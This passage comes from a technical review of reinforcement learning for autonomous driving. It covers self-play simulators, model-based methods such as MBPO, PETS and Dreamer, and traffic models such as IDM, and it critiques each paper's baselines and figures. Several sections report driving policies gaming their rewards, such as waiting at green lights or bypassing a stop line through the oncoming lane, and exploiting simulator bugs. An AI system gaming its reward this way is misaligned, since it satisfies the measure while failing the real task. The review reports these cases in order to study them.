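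*DriveZero* (2026) used PPO to train a teacher policy in 196,608 interactive worlds built from driving logs. The other traffic reacts to the policy in half of these worlds and replays the recording in the rest. Training took 2,400 updates of about 22 million samples each, or 52 billion samples in total.

| Training run | Samples | Counted per | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 1 trillion | vehicle | 8 | under 10 days | under 1,920 |
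| Jaeger and colleagues, in CARLA | 300 million | world | 8 | 1 week | about 1,340 |
| *DriveZero* | 52 billion | world | 96 | about 21 hours | about 2,020 |

The sample counts differ by a factor of more than 3,000, but the GPU time is of the same order of magnitude. GPU-hours are only a rough measure, since GPUs differ in speed and the CARLA run also relied heavily on CPUs. Still, the number of samples is a poor guide to how much computation a simulated training run needs.

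More samples help only if the reward continues to favor good driving. Jaeger and colleagues found that the reward used by Zhang and colleagues' 2021 agent sometimes taught a policy to wait at green lights until they turned red, because it earned reward for standing still at a red light. Larger batches make it easier to train on more data, but with this reward they cut the driving score from 34 to 2. With a simpler reward based mainly on route completion, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38. After further changes to the method, increasing the number of samples from 10 million to 300 million raised the score from 31 to 64.

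### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system with PufferDrive, an open-source simulator. They want to use the policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained on a detailed map of the city. On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies had driving scores of 30 and 29, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW.

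This was not an exact replication. The neural networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and they trained on 630 and 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for GIGAFLOW. Some of the failures could disappear with more training. The policy trained on 57 years of driving already collided with other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW's did.

Other failures came from the simulator and the reward, and more samples would not obviously fix them. The researchers inspected 110 cases in which the policy ran a red light in CARLA. About 84 per cent occurred because the two simulators define the offence differently. CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, and the training simulator does not. In the remaining 16 per cent, the policy had learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the simulated stop line through the oncoming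 lane, because the line covered only the lane entering the junction.

The simulated physics caused similar problems. In early experiments, the vehicles took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road, until the researchers added a limit on tyre grip. They also had to vary how strongly each vehicle responded to steering and acceleration. Without that variation, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

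A policy can exploit errors in a hand-written simulator much as it exploits errors in a learned model. Jaeger and colleagues note that writing a faster, approximate simulator is in some ways like learning a world model, except that programmers can control the approximation errors precisely. This control is an advantage when simulating stop lines and tyre grip. For example, a programmer can close a gap in a simulated stop line once someone has noticed it.

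Finding such errors gets harder as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that, once crashes were rare, programming errors caused a large share of those that remained. Gaps between map tiles, some less than a millimetre wide, caused many of the last cases of vehicles leaving the road. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the failures and corrected the program.

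### Driving from rendered images

All these policies receive exact positions and speeds, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Training on images takes more computing per sample. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) presents Gigapixel, which adds simple camera views to PufferDrive, with cars drawn as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips. Gigapixel produces 50,000 vehicle steps a second on one GPU, but running and updating a large camera-based network takes so much computing that the researchers consider direct reinforcement learning impractical.

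PPO first trains a small teacher policy that receives exact positions. A camera-based student then drives every car, and at each step it learns to copy the path the teacher would take from there. Because the student is driving, it also learns to recover from its own mistakes. Finally, the researchers use real camera data to adapt the part of the network that processes images.

The resulting policy averaged 38.5 in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained on human driving. On the hardest scenes, however, the policy scored 21.6, while the network trained on human driving scored 32.5.

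*Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPO can learn directly from images if the network and the images are small. The policy receives four camera views of 96 by 54 pixels each and trained on 50 billion samples, or about 35 million km. At medium traffic density, it ran red lights much more often than a comparable policy that received the state of each light as a number (0.058 against 0.009), perhaps because a traffic light covers only a few pixels. Larger images would show more detail, but raising the resolution to 384 by 216 cut training speed on 32 GPUs from about 1.3 million steps a second to 284,000.

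Using images also removed the unrealistic advantage of knowing where hidden cars were, which the simulator had supplied along with other exact positions. Yin and colleagues had policies approach blind corners, sometimes with another car hidden behind the corner. The policy with exact positions sped up when the road beyond was empty, while the image-based policy slowed down whether or not a car was there. The image-based policy still has to cope with the difference between coloured boxes and real camera images, which is one reason for the interest in video world models.

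### Traffic made of copies

Programmers can measure tyre grip, but they have no equivalent formula for how people drive. Self-play instead assumes that other drivers behave like the policy with different settings. *SPACeR* (2025) points out that policies trained this way can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people.

For example, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line, both driven by copies of the same policy. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome only once. The copies had learned their own way of deciding who goes first, which worked because both cars used it. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait. If each driver then misread the other's slowing down, both could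 stop or both could go.

The usual reply is that randomisation prepares the policy for many kinds of driver, including unpredictable ones, and there is evidence for this. Sisask and colleagues checked whether different reward weights produced different behaviour, and found that 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one driver from the tenth of the population whose reward weights penalised collisions least. If collisions were unrelated to the weights, the share would be 19 per cent. The policy therefore encounters reckless drivers in training. GIGAFLOW's benchmark results also show that a policy can handle traffic it has never trained with, although much of that traffic followed simple rules.

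But randomisation only varies what the designers thought to vary. A low penalty for collisions produces a driver who takes risks, not one who looks at a phone and brakes two seconds late. GIGAFLOW also moves cars, cyclists and pedestrians with the same equations. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave each type of road user its own way of moving and its own rewards. Its simulated traffic scored 0.631 for similarity to recorded traffic, compared with 0.619 for GIGAFLOW, and the score fell to 0.604 when all types shared the same rules. Part of the difference between simulated and human traffic therefore comes from design choices that can be improved.

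Recordings of human drivers supply what the designers leave out, at least for the situations recorded. However, replayed cars don't react to the policy, and *DriveZero* uses them in only half of its worlds. *Self-play reinforcement learning with minimal human data produces human-compatible autonomous driving policies* (2026) describes another method, which keeps self-play and adds a penalty for driving unlike a human. It uses 30 minutes of human driving and trains in 15 hours on a single consumer GPU. If so little data is enough, the real driving needed to correct the simulator's assumptions about people may also be easy to obtain, at least for everyday situations.

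## How a learned model replaces driving data, and how much it saves

A learned environment model can supply some of the training samples that would otherwise come from a real car or a slow simulator such as CARLA. How many it replaces depends on how the program fits the model and uses its predictions.

### Fitting a one-step model

The training data are the same samples that a model-free method would collect. A neural network receives a state and an action, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted next state ŝₜ₊₁ and the recorded one:

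loss = average of ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁‖²

Martin recommends having the network predict the change in state, which is then added to the present state. At ten steps a second, a car braking at 2 m/s² slows from 20 m/s to 19.8 m/s in one step. A network that did not account for braking and repeated the present speed would be wrong by only 1 per cent, but the same mistake is a 100 per cent error if the network has to predict the change.

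Squared error also pushes the network towards the average outcome. Suppose half of all drivers brake in some situation and the other half hold their speed. The prediction with the lowest loss is mild braking, which none of them do. A common remedy is for the network to output a bell curve for each number in the next state, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The loss for a recorded value s′ is then, apart from a constant:

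(s′ − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

If the network's speed predictions are typically wrong by 0.1 m/s, a σ of 0.1 gives a loss of about −1.8. A σ of 0.5 gives −0.7 and a σ of 0.02 gives 8.6, so the loss penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. But a bell curve has only one peak, so even if it is wide enough to include both braking and holding speed, its most likely outcome is still the mild braking in between.

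The spread σ represents randomness that would remain however much data the program collected. Having too little data adds a second kind of uncertainty. To represent it, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, use a **probabilistic ensemble**, which is several such networks, each trained on a different random resample of the data. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and can differ widely on actions that the car has hardly ever taken. For each predicted step, the program picks one network at random and draws the next state from its bell curve, so a policy can't reliably earn reward from a mistake that only one network makes.

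### Extra samples: Dyna and MBPO

The oldest way to use such a model is Dyna, which Sutton proposed in 1990. After each real step, the program updates the action values and the model. It then returns to stored states, uses the model to predict the result of an action there, and updates the action values from the prediction. It can make many such predictions for each real step. Prioritised sweeping, a refinement from 1993, starts with the states where the action values are least consistent with one another.

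MBPO (model-based policy optimization), the algorithm of Janner and colleagues, applies this idea to neural networks and uses SAC as the learner:

1. The program fits a probabilistic ensemble to all the samples collected so far.
2. The current policy takes a step in the target environment, and the program stores the sample.
3. The program draws many stored states at random. From each one it runs the current policy in the model for k steps and puts the predicted samples in a second buffer.
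4. SAC makes 20 to 40 updates with samples from the second buffer.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the program refits the ensemble at intervals.

Starting from stored states keeps the rollouts short. The program can learn about the twentieth second of a drive without predicting the first nineteen. Janner and colleagues also derive a bound on the harm from model errors, which favours short rollouts.

Even a single predicted step adds data that the replay buffer lacks. Suppose the buffer contains a moment when the gap was 30 metres and an old policy braked at 2 m/s², but the current policy would brake at 1 m/s². Ordinary SAC can only replay the harder braking, so it relies on the critic to generalise to the gentler braking. The model predicts the result of the gentler braking, which gives the critic a training target for that action.

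On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. For a hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but one-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

MBPO makes many more updates per sample than SAC normally does, and this alone could explain why it learns faster. Janner and colleagues tested this by running SAC on the hopping robot with the same range of update ratios and no predicted data. SAC learned only slightly faster than usual. This is good evidence that the model helps only if SAC is the right model-free method to run at a high update ratio.

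### Planning at every step

A program can also use a model to choose actions without any policy. At each step it generates many possible action sequences and uses the model to predict the result of each. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning limits the harm from a wrong prediction, because each new plan starts from the car's actual state.

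*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) combined this kind of planning with a probabilistic ensemble in a method called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains the sampling. For each action sequence, the program draws several possible next states, predicts onwards from each one separately, and repeats this up to the planning horizon. A sequence that usually works but sometimes ends badly therefore gets a lower average score than its most likely outcome would.

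On a simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than SAC and 125 times fewer than PPO. The choice of baseline alone therefore changed the reported saving by a factor of about 16.

One way for PETS to improve its first guesses at a good action sequence is MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which adds random changes to the previous plan and takes a weighted average of the resulting sequences. Each sequence's weight is proportional to exp(R/λ), where R is its predicted return. A smaller λ concentrates the weight on the sequences with the highest predicted return.

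This computation takes place while the car is moving. Frauenknecht and colleagues tested PETS combined with MPPI on a simulated car, using 200 sequences of 10 steps and two rounds of improvement. That comes to at least 4,000 predicted steps per action, or 40,000 per second of driving.

Ten steps also cover only one second. That is enough to follow a path, because leaving the path lowers the reward immediately. But a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² takes five seconds and 50 metres to stop. A planner that predicted only one second ahead would brake too late for a stationary queue, unless the reward penalised the approach or a value function estimated what happened after that second.

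### Gradients through the model

Predicted states are functions of earlier predicted states:

s₅ = f( f( f( f(s₁, a₁), a₂ ), a₃ ), a₄ )

If f is a neural network, a program can calculate exactly how a small change in the first action would change the predicted state four steps later, then adjust the policy to increase the predicted reward. If the ego vehicle brakes 1 m/s² harder for a single step, its speed falls by an extra 0.1 m/s, so a second later the gap is about 10 centimetres longer. The derivative gives this figure directly, whereas PPO would have to detect it among everything else that affects the gap.

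These derivatives can be unreliable because they depend on the slopes of the learned function, while the one-step loss measures only the error in its values. The slopes also multiply from step to step, so over a long rollout their product can shrink almost to zero or grow uncontrollably. Martin lists vanishing gradients and poor local optima as the usual problems. Frauenknecht and colleagues excluded these methods from their benchmark because such methods typically do not scale well with data.

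Guided policy search keeps the calculation manageable by using a linear model. Xu and colleagues used this method for the hundredfold saving over SAC that they reported in CARLA. For each time step of a drive, they fit:

sₜ₊₁ = Aₜ sₜ + Bₜ aₜ + fₜ + noise

In the task without other vehicles, the state has three numbers and the action has two (acceleration and steering). Each number in the next state therefore depends on six unknown coefficients per time step (three for the state, two for the action and a constant). The program collects only four drives before each update, so it has four equations for six unknowns. A rougher model fitted to data from all of training supplies the missing information. Its 20 components are meant to capture different driving patterns, such as going straight or turning.

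With a linear model and a quadratic cost, a standard calculation from control engineering gives the best linear controller. The program limits how far the new drives can differ from the old ones, because a linear approximation is accurate only near the data it was fitted to.

Xu and colleagues also tested the cross-entropy method as a second baseline. It draws controller parameters at random, tries them out in CARLA, and draws the next ones close to those that did best. It learns no model, but it had the same simple controller and head start as guided policy search. It levelled off after roughly 2,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for guided policy search and more than 100,000 for SAC. Most of the hundredfold saving over SAC therefore probably came from the simpler controller and the head start.

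The model still helped. Only guided policy search learned to overtake a slower vehicle satisfactorily. The cross-entropy method ended with roughly twice the cost and sometimes hit the other car or left the road.

### Four methods on one test track

Frauenknecht and colleagues compared SAC, MBPO, REDQ and the combination of PETS and MPPI on the same task. A simulated Audi e-tron had to follow a given path at given speeds, with no traffic, around a CARLA copy of a test track belonging to the car-parts maker ZF. The controller acted ten times a second. At each step it received a fixed bonus minus penalties that depended mainly on the squared distance from the path and the squared speed error. A run ended early if the car was more than three metres off the path.

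The state has 55 numbers, 22 of which describe the car, including its speeds, turning rates, steering angle and last five actions. The other 33 describe where the path lies relative to the car and how fast the car should be going. A standard model would learn to predict the whole state, which Frauenknecht and colleagues found unsuitable for trajectory control. Calculating the distance to a curved path involves several geometric operations that are hard to learn from data, and learning them is unnecessary because the formulas are known.

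The neural networks therefore predict only how the car's own state will change. The program then adds up the predicted motion to get the new position and heading, measures the distance to the path, and calculates the reward. Nothing in the learned part is specific to this track, so the same model should also work for another path with similar speeds and bends.

| Method | Learns a model | Updates per sample | Steps to approach its own best performance | Driving time |
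|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS with MPPI | yes | no policy to update | 5,000 | 8 minutes |
| MBPO | yes | 20 | 50,000 | 83 minutes |
| REDQ | no | 20 | 50,000 | 83 minutes |
| SAC | no | 1 | 500,000 | 14 hours |

PETS with MPPI learned fastest by a wide margin, but its final return was the lowest of the four. It followed the path more closely than SAC did, but its jerky steering caused high sideways acceleration. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute this to limited computing time, since a planner that can try only a few hundred sequences per step can't fine-tune its actions. MBPO and REDQ search during training, and both steered smoothly by the end.

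After 25,000 steps, or 42 minutes, MBPO and REDQ could drive the whole track, though not well, while SAC still left the path after about 500 metres. By 100,000 steps, MBPO and REDQ performed better than SAC did after 3 million.

These figures are somewhat favourable to all the methods except PETS with MPPI. Frauenknecht and colleagues ran each method with seven random seeds and plotted the best five, because a few runs of SAC, MBPO and REDQ got stuck for a long time at a return of about 20,000 out of a possible 100,000. A car with that return gets through the first bend and the straight, then fails at a narrow turn. Someone training on a real car would usually have only one run and couldn't discard it so easily. All four methods began with 5,000 steps of exploration. If the learning curves start after that phase, the 8 minutes for PETS with MPPI should be nearly 17.

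### REDQ: the same saving without a model

REDQ learned as quickly as MBPO and drove almost as well, without predicting anything about the car. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, designed it to make many updates per sample without the critic's errors getting out of hand. It trains an ensemble of critics, ten in the ZF benchmark, and calculates their target from a small random subset M, usually two of them:

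y = r + γ · [ min over i in M of Qᵢ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

This is SAC's target with a different pair of critics for each update, so an action that one critic overrates is less likely to get a high value every time. Murphy explains that the larger ensemble also reduces the target's variance.

On simulated robots, Chen and colleagues found that REDQ did at least as well as a leading model-based method, with fewer parameters and less computing time. Janner and colleagues were right that SAC gains little from 20 updates per sample, but the cause was SAC's use of only two critics. Using more critics, as REDQ does, removed this limit about as well as predicted data did.

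The tenfold saving in data over SAC on the ZF track therefore didn't require a learned model, but it did require more computation. At 20 updates per sample, MBPO and REDQ had each made about a million updates after 50,000 steps, while SAC had made 500,000 after 500,000 steps. SAC's one update per sample is better suited to problems where samples are plentiful. The baseline was otherwise reasonable, because Frauenknecht and colleagues used the same network sizes and kept other settings the same where possible.

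The stronger evidence for models in this benchmark is that PETS with MPPI drove well after eight minutes of data, when neither model-free method could. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that a dynamics model trained beforehand could also give MBPO a head start. A manufacturer could, for example, fit this model to ordinary test drives before any reinforcement learning began. The critics in REDQ can learn from old drives too, but unlike a dynamics model, they are tied to one reward function, so changing the penalty for sideways acceleration would make their estimates out of date.

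### Dreamer: predicting a compressed state

The state on the ZF track was already a short list of numbers. If the policy receives images, predicting every pixel of the next image takes a lot of computation, and most of the pixels don't matter for driving. The Dreamer algorithms learn a compressed code, or **latent state**, and predict that instead of the pixels. *Think2Drive* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2024) applied the third version, DreamerV3, to driving in CARLA.

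The latent state consists of a running memory h, which a network calculates from the previous latent state and action, and a code z for what is new at the current moment. During training, an encoder calculates z from h and the actual observation, and a predictor estimates z from h alone. Other networks use h and z to reconstruct the observation, predict the reward and predict whether the drive ends at that moment.

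The loss has three terms:

- The prediction term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the reward and the end-of-drive signal.
- A second term moves the predictor's guess towards the encoder's code.
- A third term moves the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict.

The last two use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions of z. DreamerV3 ignores divergences below 1 so that training doesn't remove useful detail from z to make it perfectly predictable. Because z is made of discrete categories, the predictor can assign one probability to the leader braking and another to it holding its speed, which a single bell curve can't do.

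The policy then trains entirely inside the model. The program encodes a recorded moment and lets the policy drive for 15 predicted steps from there. The predictor supplies z during these steps because there is no observation to encode. A critic estimates the return after the last step. The program doesn't need to generate images during these rollouts, so it can run hundreds in parallel.

### Think2Drive and its baseline

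Li and colleagues trained a policy for the second version of CARLA's leaderboard, which adds 39 kinds of difficult event, such as passing roadworks through the oncoming lane. The policy receives a stack of bird's-eye maps, drawn from the simulator's exact positions, instead of camera images, and picks one of 30 combinations of throttle, brake and steering. After three days of training on one GPU, it completed 98.6 per cent of the official test routes. Its success rate by type of event ranged from 61 per cent, for passing an accident through the oncoming lane, to 100 per cent, for a sudden stop by the car ahead.

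CARLA's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Think2Drive scored 56.8 on the official routes and a PPO agent scored 0.7. Li and colleagues say they changed only the learning algorithm and kept their other techniques, but the gap still overstates what the model contributed. The PPO agent completed 1 per cent of the official routes, whereas a PPO agent completed 96.4 per cent of the short routes in the researchers' own benchmark, which present the same kinds of event one at a time. The official routes begin with pulling out of a parking space, so an agent that can't do this scores almost nothing, however well it drives otherwise.

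The short routes give a more useful comparison. On these, Think2Drive scored 83.8 and PPO scored 57.5, and PPO hit other vehicles about seven times as often per kilometre. The advantage is substantial, but some of the techniques that Li and colleagues kept for PPO suit a model-based learner better. For example, they reset the policy to random weights midway through training so it could escape habits that only worked in easy situations. After the reset, Think2Drive still had its trained world model, while PPO had nothing comparable. Li and colleagues attribute PPO's failure partly to noisy rewards in its replay buffer, although standard PPO has no replay buffer.

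Jaeger and colleagues got large gains from a simpler reward and more samples, which is another reason to doubt that this result shows the best PPO can do. They also rebuilt Think2Drive for comparison, and had to choose a version of the DreamerV3 code because Li and colleagues had not specified which one they used.

How much driving the model saved is harder to establish than how well the policy drove. Li and colleagues tested their techniques in training runs of 500,000 steps, or 14 hours of driving at ten steps a second. Removing any one of five techniques, including the reset and a warm-up on easy routes, clearly lowered the success rate, so the world model alone does not explain the result. *PlanRL* (2026) gives its model-free CARLA agents a budget of 10 million steps, or more than 11 days of driving. That is 20 times as many steps, but those agents trained on different routes without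 the 39 added events, and they may not have needed the whole budget. A fair test would run Dreamer and a well-tuned model-free method such as REDQ on the same routes and compare their scores after equal numbers of steps.

### Raw2Drive: the same approach with cameras

*Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended Think2Drive's method to camera images by training two world models. The first, like Think2Drive's, learns from exact positions. The second receives images from several cameras and readings from a motion sensor, and learns to produce the same latent states as the first.

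During training, both models predict the same drive. At each step the program draws the random code z once, from the camera model, and gives it to both. With separate draws, one model might predict that the car ahead brakes while the other predicts that it doesn't, and forcing the two to agree would teach the camera model nothing useful. The camera policy then trains on rollouts in the camera model, with rewards from the model trained on exact positions.

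The researchers tested these choices on ten difficult routes, with three runs each. The full method scored 83.5. When the camera model also had to learn to predict rewards, the score fell to 46.6. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to the fact that two almost identical images can have very different rewards, for instance just before and just after an infraction. Without alignment of the latent states, the score was zero. The policy trained on exact positions scored 58.4 when it drove from the camera model's latent states without further training, so about 25 points came from continuing to train it inside the camera model.

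Driving from cameras is harder. On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes with one difficult event each, Raw2Drive, which uses cameras, scored 71.4 and completed 50 per cent of routes without a violation, while Think2Drive, which does not, scored 91.9 and completed 85 per cent. On the long validation routes of the official leaderboard, Raw2Drive scored 4.1 and covered an average of 9 per cent of the distance, or less than a kilometre of routes that are 7 to 10 kilometres long. Yang and colleagues argue that long routes measure driving ability poorly, because penalties accumulate and one collision can block the car for the rest of the test. That is partly true, but it can't fully explain Raw2Drive's low score, because Think2Drive scored 43.8 on the same routes.

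Training took 64 GPU-days. Yang and colleagues compare their approach with an earlier camera-based agent, MaRLn, which trained without a model for about 50 million steps. MaRLn dates from 2020 and drove on a simpler benchmark, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many samples the two world models saved.

*Raw2Drive* mainly compares its policy with policies trained by imitation, which learn to copy recorded driving. Its policy beat all the camera-based ones in its tables, the best of which scored 64.2. But by June 2026 the Bench2Drive leaderboard listed Raw2Drive at 74.4, below camera-based imitation methods such as SimLingo-Base at 85.9 and TransFuser++ at 84.2. Imitation is also competitive when the planner is given exact positions. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) trained a planner on demonstrations, and it matched the expert it had copied on one set of long CARLA routes, though not on the official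 validation routes.

CARLA suits imitation learning because good demonstrations are easy to collect there. Li and colleagues mention a hand-written planner, PDM-Lite, that can handle all 39 events and provide as many hours of recorded driving as needed. However, its developers had to adjust its settings by hand for different events, and it relies on exact data from the simulator about the other vehicles.

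## Learned models of other traffic

The ZF test track had no traffic, and the other cars in CARLA follow programmed rules. A policy meant for the road also has to deal with people, so a model that supplies its training samples has to predict what people will do, which is harder than predicting how a car responds to its brakes.

Other road users react to the ego vehicle. If it edges towards a gap in the next lane, the driver behind the gap may slow down or may close it, and the model has to predict the response even if no recording contains that situation. Rahmani and colleagues note that an automated vehicle also cannot observe other road users' goals or planned manoeuvres, and has to infer them from movement, context and traffic rules. For example, a car approaching a junction at a given position and speed may be about to turn or to go straight on, so the same observed state has two likely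 futures.

### Replay, rules and learned drivers

The simplest source of traffic is **log replay**, in which every other vehicle follows its recorded path. The traffic matches real human driving as long as the ego vehicle does what the recorded car did. But if the ego vehicle brakes earlier, the replayed car behind may drive into it.

Rule-based drivers can react to other vehicles. In the reactive traffic that *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes, for example, vehicles follow the centre of their lane at a speed set by the Intelligent Driver Model. Such drivers are less varied than real ones, and they can react late in complex traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) links these late reactions to a higher rate of collisions with the ego vehicle.

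Learned drivers are neural networks that predict each road user's next movement from the current scene. They can be both reactive and human-like, but they are trained only on the reactions in their training data.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, balances a driver's wish to reach a preferred speed against the need to keep a safe gap:

a = a_max · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)² ]

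s\* = s₀ + max( 0, vT + v·Δv / (2√(a_max·b)) )

Here v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and Δv is how fast the driver is closing on it. The desired gap s\* consists of a minimum standing distance s₀, a time gap T multiplied by the speed, and an extra distance when the driver is approaching a slower car.

Sheng, Huang and Chen (2024), in *Traffic expertise meets residual RL*, use a preferred speed v₀ of 30 m/s, a time gap of 1 second, a standing distance of 2 metres, a maximum acceleration a_max of 1 m/s², a comfortable deceleration b of 1.5 m/s² and an exponent δ of 4. Suppose a driver with these settings is doing 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a car doing 18 m/s:

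s\* = 2 + 20 + (20 · 2) / (2√1.5) = 38.3 metres

a = 1 − (20/30)⁴ − (38.3/30)² = 1 − 0.20 − 1.63 = −0.83 m/s²

The gap is shorter than the driver wants, so the driver brakes gently. If the car ahead were also travelling at 20 m/s, the desired gap would be only 22 metres and the driver would accelerate at 0.26 m/s².

Drivers with the same settings behave identically in the same situation. The formula does not cover turning off or changing lanes.

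### Learning what the formula leaves out

**Residual modelling** keeps the formula and trains a neural network to correct it:

predicted next state = IDM's prediction + network's correction

If a real driver in the example braked at 1.1 m/s², the network would have to learn only the remaining −0.27 m/s². This helps when data are scarce, because a correction close to zero still leaves a sensible prediction, whereas a barely trained network predicting the whole acceleration could give implausible values. The advantage shrinks when drivers do things the formula doesn't describe, such as swerving around an obstacle, because IDM then contributes almost nothing and the network has to learn the manoeuvre from data.

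Sheng and colleagues compared a network that corrects IDM with one that learns car-following from scratch, using 262,630 data points covering acceleration, braking, cruising and emergency stops. The network that corrects IDM learned faster and predicted more accurately at every training set size. But the data came from simulations in which the leading car held a constant speed and the follower's acceleration included random noise. The result supports the claim that starting from a good formula reduces the data needed, but it doesn't show that IDM describes real drivers well.

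### Smoothing traffic on a ring road

Sheng and colleagues then used the model to train a policy to damp stop-and-go waves. On a crowded road, when one driver brakes, the next brakes slightly harder, and the disturbance travels backwards through the traffic even if there is no obstacle. An automated car can absorb the wave by driving more steadily than the cars around it. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) cites a field experiment on a circular track in which adding an automated car cut fuel consumption by 40 per cent.

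Flow is a software framework that turns the control of partly automated traffic into a reinforcement learning task in the traffic simulator SUMO. Wu and colleagues used it to train policies without a learned model. With 5 to 10 per cent of vehicles automated, average speeds were at least 40 per cent higher than with human driving alone, and on a single-lane ring the policies came close to the theoretical optimum. Since model-free learning can solve the ring-road task, a learned model would be worth using there only if it reduced the data needed.

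Sheng and colleagues tested three roads:

- The ring is 220 to 270 metres long and has 22 vehicles, one of them automated.
- The figure-eight has 14 vehicles, one of them automated, which cross each other's path at a junction without traffic lights.
- The merge road is a 700-metre highway with a slip road, and 10 per cent of the vehicles on the highway are automated.

The policy's inputs are the car's speed and the gaps and relative speeds of the vehicles directly ahead and behind. Its action is the sum of a fixed controller's output and a learned correction. The fixed controller targets the car's recent average speed, plus up to 1 m/s if the gap ahead is large. The car therefore doesn't match brief speed-ups in the traffic ahead, which leaves it a larger gap when that traffic slows again. If the gap ahead falls below 4 metres, the controller matches the speed of the car in front.

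TRPO learns the correction from a mix of SUMO and model-predicted samples, with shorter rollouts when the model is less accurate. The table shows the results on the ring at the end of training.

| Method | Learned model | Fixed controller | Reward | Average speed (m/s) | Spread of speeds (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | none | no | 1,049 | 3.24 | 0.38 |
| PPO | none | no | 1,057 | 3.43 | 0.75 |
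| TRPO | none | no | 1,699 | 3.42 | 0.55 |
| TRPO | neural network | no | 1,717 | 3.55 | 0.73 |
| TRPO | IDM plus network | no | 1,633 | 3.53 | 0.57 |
| Full method | IDM plus network | yes | 1,754 | 4.04 | 0.48 |

The full method's reward is only 3 per cent higher than plain TRPO's, but its average speed is 18 per cent higher. A rough calculation suggests there was little left to gain. If 22 cars, each 5 metres long, are evenly spaced on a 245-metre ring, the gaps are about 6.1 metres. At low speed, IDM drivers with these settings keep a gap of about 2 metres plus the distance they travel in one second, so smooth traffic would move at about 4.1 m/s.

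### How much the traffic model contributed

The final gain appears only with the fixed controller. Without it, the model that included IDM finished below both plain TRPO and the purely neural model. Sheng and colleagues do not report results for the fixed controller alone, or for the fixed controller with a correction learned by ordinary TRPO. Either could have done as well as the full method, so the learned model may have contributed nothing to the gain in the last row.

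Each average comes from three training runs, and the paper's table doesn't show the spread between runs. The three versions of TRPO without the controller differ by at most 84 points, which could be due to chance.

IDM was also an unusually good starting point because the simulated human drivers follow it themselves, with random noise (a standard deviation of 0.2) added to their acceleration. The formula is therefore correct for the car behind the ego vehicle, and only unpredictable noise remains. The car ahead is harder to predict because it responds to a vehicle the policy can't observe. There the network can learn the effect of the missing information, but not how people differ from IDM. The experiment shows how residual modelling works when the formula is correct, and even then it did not raise the final reward without the controller.

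The gains were larger on the figure-eight, where the full method scored 863 and the best baseline, TRPO, scored 542. The full method averaged 6.41 m/s there, compared with 2.30 m/s for SAC, the fastest baseline. On the merge road, the full method scored 493 and SAC scored 450. Sheng and colleagues removed parts of the method only on the ring, so these results don't show how much the model and the controller each contributed either.

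They also left out detailed collision results, saying that collisions were rare with every method and did not help to distinguish the methods. They attributed the rarity to the 1 m/s² limit on the automated cars' acceleration and braking. That is plausible on the ring, where cars moved at walking and jogging speeds. On the merge road, traffic averaged about 17 m/s, and a car braking at 1 m/s² from that speed needs 17 seconds and about 145 metres to stop, so collision figures would have been useful.

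One claim in the paper conflicts with its own results. Sheng and colleagues report that replacing TRPO with PPO in their method gave a reward on the ring 483 per cent higher than ordinary PPO's. Ordinary PPO scored 1,057 in the main comparison, so a 483 per cent increase would put the reward above 6,000. The highest reward for the ring in the paper's tables is 1,754, which is 66 per cent above PPO. The 483 per cent figure may refer to an earlier stage of training or a different reward scale, but the paper doesn't explain it. The corresponding figure for SAC, 34 per cent, is compatible with the table.

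The first term of the printed reward formula increases as traffic slows, which contradicts the accompanying text. This is probably a misprint, but it makes average speed a better guide to performance than reward.

The evidence for faster early learning is stronger. The full method had higher rewards from the first rounds of training on all three roads, and it also learned faster on the ring with 5, 11 or 22 vehicles. Much of this early advantage must come from the controller, which drives sensibly before any learning. But the purely neural model, which had no controller, also improved faster than plain TRPO, though less steadily. Early learning matters on a real road because a policy drives worst at the start of training. Training took about 37 per cent longer than with plain TRPO, which is reasonable if real driving is the scarce resource.

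### Traffic models learned from recordings

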